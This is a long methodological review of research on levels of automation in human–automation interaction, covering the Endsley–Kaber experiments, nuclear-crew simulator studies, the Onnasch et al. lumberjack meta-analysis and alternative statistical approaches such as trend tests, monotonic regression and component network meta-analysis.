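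Boxes of different colours and sizes moved across a screen at different speeds towards a deadline in the centre. Participants earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. A partly eliminated box earned nothing. There were too many boxes to eliminate all of them, so participants needed a strategy.

Thirty university students each did four ten-minute trials. In two of these, the automation failed three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about the state of the task. There were only 60 failure trials, about six per level, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences between levels.

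| Measure | Better levels | Worse levels |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with while the automation worked | 2 and 3 | 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 |
| Boxes that reached the centre | 7 and 8 (fewest) | 1 (most) |
| Recovery after a failure | 2 and 4, where the student shared the implementing | 3 and 8 |
| Understanding of priorities and progress | 6, 8, 9 and 10 | 1 to 5, and 7 |

The best level for routine performance depended on which of the two measures was used. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3 but let the fewest reach the centre at levels 7 and 8.

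### Level number or role

None of these measures improved or worsened steadily with the level number. Suppose we score the two levels with poor recovery, 3 and 8, as 1 and the other eight as 0. Levels 3 and 8 lie equally far from the middle of the list, so a straight line fitted to these scores has a slope of exactly zero. A researcher who relied on the slope would conclude that the level made no difference to recovery.

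For situation awareness, a fitted line would show a misleading trend. If we score the four better levels 1 and the other six 0, the slope is positive for every possible spacing of the levels, and with the codes 1 to 10 the level number accounts for 61% of the variation between levels. But level 7 is an exception that the level number can't explain. The roles explain the whole pattern, because the student alone selected at levels 1 to 5 and 7, and the computer selected or helped to select at the four better levels.

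Level 7 is also an exception only because of the published numbering. The rigid system (7) and blended decision making (6) are incomparable, so they could equally be listed in the opposite order. The four levels with better awareness would then be the top four.

The results for generating options were different. Students performed worse when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone, so performance didn't follow the order "human, both, computer" even on this one dimension. The order itself could still be valid, because an ordered variable can have a U-shaped effect. For example, people are less comfortable at both low and high temperatures, though temperature is an interval scale.

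Kaber and Endsley interpreted their results by role, such as selecting an option or implementing it. Students performed better when the computer helped with implementation, as long as the automation worked, but those who had queued boxes for the computer in advance recovered badly when it failed. Who selected the option made no significant difference to performance. According to the 1999 paper, students had a lower workload when the computer selected it.

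The roles fit the results better than the numbers do, but the ten levels don't fully separate the roles. Manual control (1) and action support (2) differ in monitoring as well as implementing, so the advantage of level 2 may not come from implementing alone. The roles also don't explain why recovery was worst at levels 3 and 8, since the computer also did all the implementing at levels 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that students who queued boxes were thinking about future tasks when the failure came. Queueing is part of how the student gives instructions, and their table of roles has no column for it.

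### Other tasks, other best levels

Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, added a second task, watching a gauge. Thirty people used five of the ten levels: batch processing (3), shared control (4), blended decision making (6), supervisory control (9) and full automation (10). The automation was on for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100% of the time.

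The level mainly affected situation awareness and performance on the main task, while the share of time the automation was on mainly affected workload and the gauge task. Batch processing, the lowest-numbered of the five levels, gave the best overall performance. Having the automation on all the time was the best setting overall, but batch processing was not the best level in that setting. The benefit of a given level therefore depended on how much of the time the automation was on.

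Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley (2000), in *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, used a simulated robot for handling nuclear materials instead of the earlier task with boxes on a screen. Higher levels generally improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. Intermediate levels were better for situation awareness and for manual control after a failure.

In routine performance, low levels did better on one measure in the box experiment, and high levels did better in the robot experiment. In a 2018 paper on models of human–automation interaction, Kaber acknowledged that the trends across such studies are inconsistent. His remedy, as summarised in his slides *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), was to give designers descriptive accounts of how people respond to each level. In the same slides,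 Kaber credits Christopher Wickens with the related point that models of levels need to account for discontinuities in people's responses. Such jumps are a problem for any analysis that assumes equal steps have equal effects.

The change of task is one possible reason for the inconsistency. Implementing means clicking on boxes in one experiment and moving a robot arm in the other, where a computer may save far more effort. Two experiments can therefore use the same level and the same roles but automate different amounts of work.

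### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Much of the debate about levels concerns the lumberjack model, named after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". According to this model, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. Wickens and others based it on pooled results from experiments, most of which did not use professional operators in realistic settings.

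In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, and a valve could fail to close during the task. The four levels were manual procedures and three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system.

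The experiment dates from 2002, and its designers had not planned it as a test of the lumberjack model. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation, gave these results from their reanalysis:

| Measure | What happened at higher levels | Overall test across the four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
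| Response time and task performance | No effect found | – |
| Workload | No effect found | – |
| Operators' ratings of being out of the loop | More difficulty | F(3, 63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | F(3, 63) = 14.69, p ≤ 0.01 |

The slides give an effect size of 0.30 for situation awareness. This is a partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once other effects are set aside. The overall test implies a much smaller figure:

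(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11.

The 0.30 comes from the linear contrast, which weights the four levels −3, −1, 1 and 3 and so assumes equal steps between them. The overall test, which gave 0.11, covers any difference among the four means and makes no assumption about spacing. The two figures can differ because the contrast tests only one pattern, against its own error term.

If awareness rose at every step, the spacing assigned to the levels affects the size of the result but not its direction. But the linear contrast can't show that awareness rose at every step. Suppose awareness were equal at the first three levels and jumped at the fourth. The contrast would still capture 60% of the variation between the means, and with enough crews it would be significant. An engineer deciding whether to install the second level would want to know whether awareness rose steadily or only at the fourth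 level.

An earlier experiment on a French simulator found that routine performance was more efficient with automated procedures, but found no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. It is weaker evidence because most participants were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the computerised procedures.

The order of the conditions in a 1998 study was in doubt. Three experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification against simulator records. One index counted how often controllers, protections and automatic programs acted, and subtracted the number of manual replacements. Another used how long each was active. The indexes gave conflicting results, and the researchers could not reproduce the experts' classification. They could justify almost any classification of the scenarios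 by choosing among the indexes.

No statistical method can fix that, because even an analysis that treats level as two named conditions needs each scenario assigned to the correct one. The designers also deliberately let the level vary with the scenario for realism, so either could have caused a difference in performance.

### What failed, and what the crews knew

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the experiment with the licensed crews in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most serious objection is that the valve failed in this experiment, whereas the lumberjack model predicts what happens when the automation fails, for example when a procedure system goes down or recommends a wrong step. More help from a working procedure system might well make a crew better at dealing with a broken valve.

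Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2024 that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Automation that works as designed can still mislead people when the sensors or equipment it depends on fail, as in the 737 MAX crashes. It is reasonable to extend the definition to such cases. But if the procedure system kept giving sound guidance about the valve, it did not fail even under the wider definition, and the objection still applies to this experiment.

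The measure of situation awareness is also open to question. After the scenarios, operators judged which plant measurements had been important. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed, and may be able to answer from general knowledge of the plant. In their presentation, Jamieson and Skraaning replied to criticism of the measure by noting that it responds to changes in the scenario and had worked well in a study of teamwork. This is evidence that it measures more than fixed knowledge, but not that it measures awareness of the plant's current state.

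With only eight crews, the experiment may also have had too little statistical power to detect harm to failure performance, so finding none is not strong evidence that there was none. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that similar experiments in the same laboratory had detected the effects they expected. That helps only if those effects were about as large as the harm this experiment was looking for. Confidence intervals would help more, because they would show whether the data are compatible with a harm large enough to matter.

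Wickens and colleagues also noted that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine and failure performance. They thought the operators' ratings deserved more weight, because operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher levels of automation, as the model predicts. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex workplaces.

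The experiment gives some reason to doubt that more automation always reduces awareness, but little reason to doubt the prediction about automation failures. Both sides discussed the four levels as increasing degrees of automation, and the reply did not challenge the linear contrast's assumption that the levels were equally spaced.

### Planned comparisons

A researcher who wants to know about one change in design can choose the relevant means before seeing the data and compare only those. Such a planned comparison has the form

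c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cₖmₖ,

where the m's are the means for the levels and the c's are weights that add up to zero. To test whether it helps to have the computer join in generating options, one can use four of Endsley and Kaber's levels:

(m₄ + m₅)/2 − (m₂ + m₃)/2.

Levels 2 and 4 differ only in who generates the options, and so do levels 3 and 5. Comparing the levels within each pair doesn't depend on their order or the distance between them, so it works even though neither level 3 nor level 4 can be ranked above the other.

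Planned comparisons can't separate the effects of things that always change together, such as monitoring and implementing between levels 1 and 2. They also no longer protect against chance findings if the researcher picks them after looking at the means, or makes many without a correction.

Comparisons between specific levels would suit experiments on workload and trust like the one in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025). A plant operator choosing between two versions of a procedure system needs to know the difference between them more than the average effect per level.

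### Trend tests

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test suits experiments in which different people work at each level. It pairs every person at a lower level with every person at a higher level and counts the pairs in which the person at the higher level scored better, with ties counting as half:

J = the sum of Uᵢⱼ over all pairs of levels i < j,

where Uᵢⱼ is the count for levels i and j. The researcher compares J with the value that chance would produce. Recoding the levels as 0, 1 and 10 changes nothing, because the test uses only which level is higher.

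Page's test is for experiments in which each person works at every level. It ranks each person's scores from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks at each level to get R₁ to Rₖ, and computes

L = 1 × R₁ + 2 × R₂ + … + k × Rₖ.

The multipliers are the levels' positions in the predicted order, regardless of how the levels are numbered. A large L means that higher ranks tend to occur at higher levels.

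Both tests solve the problem of spacing, but neither can confirm that every step goes in the same direction. Suppose the three groups with means of 10, 16 and 12 have ten people each, and no group's scores overlap with another's. The person at the higher level scores higher in all 100 pairings between the first two levels, all 100 between the first and third, and none between the second and third. J is therefore 200, against 150 expected by chance, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. The result is a significant upward trend, even though everyone at the top level did worse than everyone at the middle one.

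The researcher also needs a justified order of levels. If an experiment includes both batch processing and shared control, which can't be ranked against each other, the researcher could leave that pair out of the sum and compute the p-value by repeatedly shuffling people among the levels. The test still uses the order of the pairs that can be ranked.

### Estimating the size of each step

Trend tests give a p-value but no estimate of how much each step matters. Paul-Christian Bürkner and Emmanuel Charpentier (2020), in *Modelling Monotonic Effects of Ordinal Predictors in Bayesian Regression Models*, proposed a regression that estimates the steps from the data. If the levels are numbered x = 0, 1, …, D, then

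predicted score = β₀ + β × D × (ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζₓ),

where the ζ's (zetas) are zero or positive and add up to 1. At x = 0 the sum is empty, so β₀ is the score at the lowest level. β is the average change per step, and each ζ is the share of the total change that occurs at one step.

For means of 10, 12 and 16, D is 2 and the total change is 6, so β is 3. The first step accounts for a third of the change and the second for two thirds, so ζ₁ = 1/3 and ζ₂ = 2/3. A straight line would require both shares to be one half.

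The model assumes that the effect never reverses direction. Given means of 10, 16 and 12, its closest fit is 10, 14 and 14, which hides the drop at the top level. A researcher should therefore also fit a model that treats the levels as separate conditions and check whether it predicts the data better. Because the method is Bayesian, the results also depend on a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. With few participants, the prior may largely determine the estimated shares.

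The estimated steps describe the effect on one outcome in one experiment. Situation awareness might change mostly at the first step and workload mostly at the last. The distances between levels would differ by outcome, so the ζ's don't turn the levels into an interval scale of automation.

### Crossing the dimensions

A researcher can also drop the level number and vary the dimensions separately. In a crossed design, every setting of one dimension occurs with every setting of another. Endsley and Kaber's levels 2 to 5 already form one:

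| | Student and computer implement | Computer implements |
|---|---|---|
| Student generates the options | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Student and computer generate the options | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The student selects and both monitor at all four levels. Comparing the rows gives the effect of generating, and comparing the columns gives the effect of implementing. One can also check whether the effect of one depends on the other, which is called an interaction. Students dealt with more boxes at the levels in the top row than at those in the bottom row.

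These four levels cannot be fully ranked because levels 3 and 4 are not comparable, but a crossed design needs both. If the researcher dropped level 4 to get a clean order of 2, 3 and 5, they could measure the effect of generating only where the computer does all the implementing, and could not tell whether the effect was the same where it does not. A fully ordered set of levels is therefore poorly suited to separating the effects of its dimensions.

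Zhang and colleagues' 2024 diversion study also used a crossed design. It tested every combination of recommendations and continuous support, so the researchers could see what each kind of help contributed.

Straitouri and colleagues took a related approach in their 2025 firefighting game. They varied one measured quantity, the margin ε, so they could find the best setting without deciding how far apart two levels were. A straight line fitted to their results would have missed the peak between the extremes.

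Crossing four dimensions with two settings each makes 16 conditions, some of which may be contradictory. Even four conditions are expensive to run with licensed nuclear crews. Most experimenters will have to choose two dimensions and hold the others fixed, and their results will then apply to the settings they chose.

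## Level as the variable in a meta-analysis

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments to test the lumberjack model. They could not choose systems that would be easy to compare, so they ranked systems only within each experiment.

### From experiments to ranks

Onnasch and colleagues ranked systems by degree of automation, which combines the level with the stage of information processing. A computer can gather information, analyse it, select an action or carry the action out. In a hospital, these four stages might be flagging an abnormal symptom, diagnosing the patient, recommending a treatment and running the infusion pump. The ranking rests on three postulates, which apply when everything else is equal:

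- A higher level within a stage is more automation.
- A later stage is more automation.
- A combination of higher levels and more automated stages is more automation.

Within each experiment, the researchers gave manual control 0 and numbered the automated conditions 1, 2, 3 and so on, from least to most automated. They then ranked the same conditions on each outcome. Two conditions tied unless the original study had found a significant difference between them (p < 0.05).

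The next step was to compute Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. It considers every pair of conditions. If C pairs have the same order on both variables, D pairs have opposite orders, and there are N pairs in all, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / N.

If some conditions tie on the outcome, the divisor becomes √(N × M), where M is the number of pairs that don't tie. The researchers calculated one tau for each outcome in each experiment, then averaged the taus across experiments.

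One of the 18 experiments comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In it, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and dealt with its faults. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three had aids that diagnosed each fault, diagnosed it and listed the necessary actions, or did both and also carried out the actions once the student confirmed. After three blocks of trials with the aids, everyone went back to manual control. The ranks below fit the experiment's results and reproduce the published taus (a higher rank is better):

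| Condition | Degree of automation | Routine performance | Failure performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 0 | 1 | – | 4 |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Kendall's tau** | | **0.91** | **−0.82** | **−0.71** |

The manual group has no rank for failure performance because it had no automation to lose. The remaining three groups form three pairs. The students with the fullest aid did worse than each of the other two groups, and those two groups tied, so tau is (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2) = −0.82.

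The three aids tie on situation awareness, so the tau of −0.71 comes entirely from the difference between having an aid and having none. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group followed it, with no significant difference between the groups. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Because manual control has rank 0, the effect of having any automation at all can look like strong evidence that more automation reduces awareness.

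### The averages

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The published p for workload is 0.056, but the published t value of −1.284 corresponds to p = 0.11. Failure performance here refers only to performance after the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand.

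The signs match the lumberjack model, and Onnasch and colleagues considered it fairly conclusively confirmed. The evidence is strong for routine performance but weaker for the other results, especially workload, where two experiments found large effects in the opposite direction.

This design avoids two of the problems with level numbers. Tau depends only on order, so the steps between conditions need not be equal. The ranks restart in each experiment, so researchers don't have to decide whether an aid for pilots is more automated than an aid for air traffic controllers.

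However, an average tau doesn't show where on the scale an effect occurs. An experiment that compares two similar aids counts as much as one that runs from manual control to full automation. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell from ranks whether the trade-off was linear. Yet they concluded that each increase in the degree of automation seems to raise the risk of poor performance after a breakdown. An average of −0.34 doesn't support a claim about each step, because a single large drop can also produce a negative tau. In the life-support experiment, adding the list of actions had no detected harmful effect.

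### Whether the order within each experiment is correct

The design still requires a correct order of conditions within each experiment. Onnasch and colleagues based their order on dominance. They said that a mixed case, where one system has a higher level at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage, can't be ranked. They reported that none of the 18 experiments they analyzed contained a mixed case.

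The second postulate goes further than dominance. Wickens and others introduced degree of automation in 2010, and Manzey and colleagues quote them as saying that it rises with "both higher levels within a stage and by including later stages". A system that adds a later stage and keeps the earlier ones dominates the system without the addition. But if one machine only diagnoses patients and another only chooses treatments for patients whom a doctor has diagnosed, neither dominates the other, because each does something the other leaves to the doctor. The second postulate still ranks the machine that chooses treatments higher. Onnasch and colleagues noted that systems that automate later stages usually automate the earlier ones too, which makes this problem rarer but doesn't remove it.

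Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment is a good test of the claim about mixed cases because its ten levels include three incomparable pairs. However, those pairs are incomparable by role, and roles don't match stages one-to-one. Monitoring corresponds roughly to gathering information, and implementing to carrying out the action, but generating options and selecting one both belong to the action selection stage.

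Merging these two roles into one stage removes some of the difficulty. The human selects the action in a rigid system (7), shares the selection in blended decision making (6) and gives it up in automated decision making (8). If the level of action selection depends mainly on who selects, the three can be ranked, but 7 comes below 6, the reverse of the published numbering.

Batch processing (3) and shared control (4) remain a mixed case. Shared control is more automated in selecting an action, the earlier stage, but less automated in implementing it, the later one. Onnasch and colleagues said this pattern was absent. Counting shared work as work the computer does alone would again remove the conflict.

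### The cost of a wrong order

If there are no ties, swapping two neighbouring conditions changes tau by 2/N, because it turns one agreeing pair into a disagreeing one, or the reverse.

| Conditions in the experiment | Pairs | Change in that experiment's tau | Change in an average of nine experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

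With three conditions, for example, ranking two of them in the wrong order can lower the correlation from 1 to 0.33. If those two tie on the outcome, the error doesn't change the correlation.

Endsley and Kaber's experiment has ten conditions, so the mixed case hardly affects its tau. The overall result also didn't come from including this experiment. Its taus were 0.64 for routine performance, 0.03 for failure performance, 0.80 for workload and 0.60 for situation awareness, and the last three go against the lumberjack model. Without it, the average tau would be −0.38 instead of −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.34 instead of −0.24 for workload, and would stay at about 0.50 for routine performance.

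The same mixed case matters more in experiments with fewer conditions. Kaber's dissertation used batch processing and shared control among its five levels, and the meta-analysis seems to include that work as a 2004 article. With five conditions, reversing the order of these two levels can change tau by 0.20.

### How significance tests create ties

Even if every order is correct, the taus depend on how many people took part. If no pair goes against the expected direction, the formula for tau with ties reduces to

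τ = √(M / N),

the square root of the share of pairs that differed significantly. A larger experiment detects more differences, so it has fewer ties and a larger tau, even if automation has the same effect.

Suppose an experiment compares two aids, and the true difference between them is half a standard deviation. A standard test would detect the difference about 25% of the time with 14 people per aid, as in the life-support experiment, and about 80% of the time with 64. Tau is 1 when the difference is significant and counts as 0 when it isn't, so tau would average about 0.25 across experiments of the smaller size and 0.80 across those of the larger size.

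This also makes it risky to compare the averages for different outcomes. The larger tau for routine performance may mean that automation has a larger effect on it than on failure performance. But many experiments measure routine performance over dozens of events and failure performance over only a few, which makes a failure effect of the same size harder to detect.

Ties based on significance can also fail to form a ranking. In the life-support experiment, the oxygen level stayed outside its target range for an average of 142.5 seconds with diagnosis alone, 137.6 seconds when the aid also listed actions, and 103.1 seconds when it also executed them. The fullest aid was significantly better than diagnosis alone (p < 0.03) but not significantly better than the middle aid (p < 0.07), and the middle aid did not differ significantly from diagnosis alone. If nonsignificant differences count as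 ties, the middle aid ties with both of the others, but those two don't tie with each other. No set of ranks can represent that, because ties in a ranking are transitive. Another measure, the time taken to identify a fault, put the fullest aid clearly ahead of both, so the combined ranking had an order.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticised a different human factors review for using significance to score and select published effects, arguing that such selection makes effects look larger than they are. The criticism applies only partly to Onnasch and colleagues, who kept nonsignificant results and counted them as ties. Counting them as ties pulls tau towards zero, but counting every significant difference in full, however small, pushes it away from zero, so the net bias could go either way.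 Onnasch and colleagues thought they might have underestimated the trends. They used this method because few of the original studies reported effect sizes.

### A boundary between information and action

Onnasch and colleagues also proposed that the step from supporting information analysis to supporting action selection matters more than the others. For the six experiments that included this step, they reported an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 overall. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the computer takes over some of the choice of action.

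The six taus for routine performance in their own table average 0.74, not 0.68. More seriously, only two of the six experiments have a tau for failure performance: the life-support experiment, at −0.82, and a 2011 experiment by Juliane Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, at −1. These average −0.91, so the published −0.90 rests on them. Both experiments come from the same Berlin laboratory and use the same simulated task.

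Neither shows the drop at the proposed boundary. In the life-support experiment, performance after the breakdown was worse only for students whose aid had carried out the actions, whereas the proposed boundary runs between the group given a diagnosis alone and the group given the list of actions. The evidence is also thin. The type of aid had no significant effect on how many faults students diagnosed correctly or how quickly they did so. It affected only the control of oxygen, and Manzey and colleagues found that effect by comparing the two less automated groups, pooled, with the third (p < 0.05).

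The 2011 experiment compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also carried out the repair procedure. It had no aid that stopped at recommending actions, so it can't show whether the harm came from recommending actions or from carrying them out. Its 32 students worked once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Those who had used the aid that carried out repairs had more trouble returning to manual control at night than during the day, while those with the diagnostic aid did not. With two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of 1 or −1, so the −1 doesn't measure the size of the effect.

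A single boundary could still explain the results better than the rank does. To check, one can replace the degree of automation with a code of 0 below a boundary and 1 above it, and recalculate tau for failure performance:

| What predicts failure performance | Life-support experiment, 2012 | Sleep-loss experiment, 2011 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by degree of automation | −0.82 | −1 | −0.91 |
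| Whether the computer helps select actions | −0.50 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Whether the computer carries out actions | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The best predictor is whether the computer carries out the actions. A simple explanation is that students with the other two aids still controlled the system by hand during fault repairs, so they kept practising the skill they later needed. But this boundary was chosen after seeing the results of two experiments, so it is still a hypothesis to test in a new experiment. The tie between the two less automated groups also comes from pooling those two experiments.

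The proposed boundary has better support when automation gives wrong advice than when it breaks down. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Inaccurate information hurt the pilots' performance more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified the kind of icing. Rovira and others found that wrong advice harmed command decisions most when the aid recommended one specific option. Neither experiment contributes to the −0.90, because that figure covers only breakdowns.

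In the life-support experiment, by contrast, the type of aid made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong advice. The error was in the diagnosis, which all three aids provided. The boundary that matters may therefore depend on which part of the automation fails. Someone who relies on a computer to carry out actions loses practice at doing so, while someone who relies on its recommendations may follow bad ones, and a single rank can't distinguish between these risks.

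### The experiments closest to real work

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2018 that the 18 experiments say little about complex workplaces. In 14 of them, the participants were students. They extracted the taus from the other four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear crews:

| Participants | Routine performance | Failure performance | Subjective workload | Situation awareness |
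|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | – | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |

They saw little evidence here for a model that predicts the effects of automation in complex work. They also suggested that removing these four experiments would make the model look better for simple laboratory tasks. It would, because the average tau for routine performance is 0.05 in the four and 0.66 in the other 12 experiments that measured it.

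Four taus ranging from −0.82 to 1 are too few to establish that contrast. A 95% confidence interval for their average covers every possible value of tau. The zeros are also hard to interpret, because professional operators are difficult to recruit and the resulting small samples produce ties. The table contains only one result for failure performance.

The tau of 1 for the nuclear operators' situation awareness is doubtful too. Under the ranking method, four levels of automation give a tau of 1 only if all six pairs differ significantly. The overall test of those levels had p = 0.05. Even if the means were evenly spaced, neighbouring levels would then differ by only about 0.9 standard errors, assuming the same error for every comparison. The linear contrast that Jamieson and Skraaning cite can't show that every pair differs. They also had doubts about the ranking method.

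The table therefore doesn't refute the lumberjack model, and Wickens and colleagues said the same of the nuclear experiment. But the table does show that the average of 0.51 for routine performance comes mainly from students, so an engineer designing a control room should not assume it applies there.

### How later meta-analyses code level

Later meta-analyses on related questions have mostly used categories instead of ranks. Many concern driving, where the SAE levels supply ready-made groups.

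*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. A take-over time is how long drivers need to resume control after a warning or a critical event. The paper codes level as 0 for SAE Level 2, where the driver must watch the road, and 1 for Level 3 or higher, where the driver does not have to. The average was 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at the higher levels.

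Comparing two categories requires no assumption about the spacing between levels, but the categories still differ in several ways at once. Studies at the higher levels more often gave drivers a request to take over (a rank correlation of 0.65 with level) and another task (0.34), and they tended to allow more time before a collision (0.35). These differences bias the comparison in different directions, because a request tends to shorten the take-over time and a longer time limit tends to lengthen it. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model that included warning sounds and vibrations, visual tasks, handheld devices and urgency, and the higher levels still had longer take-over times, but other differences between the studies could contribute to that result.

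Shahini and Zahabi (2022) compared manual, partially automated and highly automated driving in a meta-analysis of 45 studies. Drivers dealt with critical incidents more safely in manual driving than in either of the other two categories. This finding consists of two separate comparisons with manual driving, so it would hold however the categories were numbered.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, compared manual driving only with Level 2, using 41 studies with 1,482 participants. They excluded studies that involved only Level 3, partly because they considered the two levels meaningfully different. Level 2 drivers looked away from the road and did other things more often than manual drivers, but their mental workload did not differ significantly. Combining Levels 2 and 3 as "automated" would have mixed drivers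 who were breaking the rules by looking away with drivers who were allowed to look away.

Other reviews examine variables other than level. *Teaming With Technology* compares adaptive automation, whose level or assistance changes during use, with static automation or manual work. An adaptive system has no single level to enter as a number. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found that, of the factors it examined, task type had the strongest association with situation awareness. This is a reason to be careful about averaging over tasks as different as flying and monitoring a life-support system.

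### Categories and components in place of ranks

A variable that might explain why results differ between studies is called a moderator. A categorical moderator gives each category its own effect and assumes nothing about order. For a standardised difference d between an aid and manual control, a simple model is

d = b₀ + b₁S + b₂E,

where S is 1 if the computer recommends an action and 0 if not, and E is 1 if it carries the action out and 0 if not. An aid that only diagnoses has effect b₀, and the other coefficients are the additional effects of recommending and executing. Two aids that can't be ranked against each other can both go into this model. An aid that executes actions without recommending them would have S = 0 and E = 1.

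The weakness is that such a model often compares different studies, which may also differ in their participants, tasks or warnings, as the driving studies do. Network meta-analysis reduces this problem by building on comparisons made within each study. Suppose some experiments compare aid A with manual control, and others compare aid B with manual control. The difference between the aids is then

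(B − manual) − (A − manual) = B − A.

This indirect comparison is valid only if the two sets of experiments are similar in everything else that changes the effects. Each design is a separate point in the network, so the method requires only names for the designs, not a ranking.

In a component network meta-analysis, a design's effect is the sum of the effects of its parts. The times that students in the life-support experiment took to identify a fault show how this works:

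| Aid | Components | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | diagnosis | 28.3 s |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | diagnosis + list | 28.5 s |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | diagnosis + list + execution | 20.9 s |

Adding the list increased the time by 0.2 seconds (28.5 − 28.3), and adding execution reduced it by 7.6 seconds (28.5 − 20.9). The 2011 experiment compared the first aid with the third, so it could only contribute an estimate of the two effects combined. A network meta-analysis would use both kinds of evidence and give more weight to the more precise estimates. An average tau would treat adding the list and adding execution as successive increases on the same scale.

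The simplest version assumes that a component has the same effect whatever else the system does, but a recommendation might help more when people can see the diagnosis behind it. A model can include such interactions if enough experiments vary the components separately. If every system that executes actions also recommends them, nobody can tell from the data how execution would work without recommendations.

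Categorical moderators are already common in research on driving. None of the meta-analyses described here used a component network, and there may be no published example of one applied to levels of automation. The main obstacle is that a network needs the size of each difference and its uncertainty, and many older studies reported only whether the difference was significant. The same problem led Onnasch and colleagues to use ranks.

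## Describing a system by several measures instead of one level

A researcher can describe a system by a profile of several measures instead of a single level. A profile keeps details that a single level hides, but many systems can't be ranked against each other by their profiles. Some of the measures that researchers have proposed are also not fully ordered themselves.

### Task, resources and authority

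Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, treated automation as delegation, like giving work to an assistant. He used three dimensions:

- Abstraction is how broad a task the automation takes on. Arranging a whole business trip is broader than booking one specified flight.
- Aggregation is how many resources the automation controls, such as money or vehicles.
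- Authority is how far the automation can act without checking with anyone.

Miller reads the Sheridan–Verplank scale as a list of authority relationships, which gives little information about the task. A computer that dims the cabin lights and one that diverts the aircraft can both be at level 7.

He also wrote that a system has more automation when any one of the three dimensions is higher. Taken literally, this rule can make each of two systems more automated than the other. For example, one travel program might have a $5,000 budget but need approval for every booking, while another can spend only $100 but books without asking. The first ranks higher on aggregation and the second on authority. The rule works only if the other dimensions stay equal.

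Miller's main example is a drone mission called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft flies close to a target and photographs it. The operator can give each subtask its own authority:

| Subtask | Authority | What the computer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Get airborne | Approval | Make a plan and carry it out once the operator agrees |
| Fly to the target | Full | Plan and fly the route without reporting |
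| Photograph the target | Recommend | Suggest a plan and leave the decision to the operator |
| Finish up ("destage") | Inform | Act, and report what it did |

This mission has no single level of authority. If another operator gave full authority for getting airborne and required approval for the flight to the target, the two missions could not be ranked by authority.

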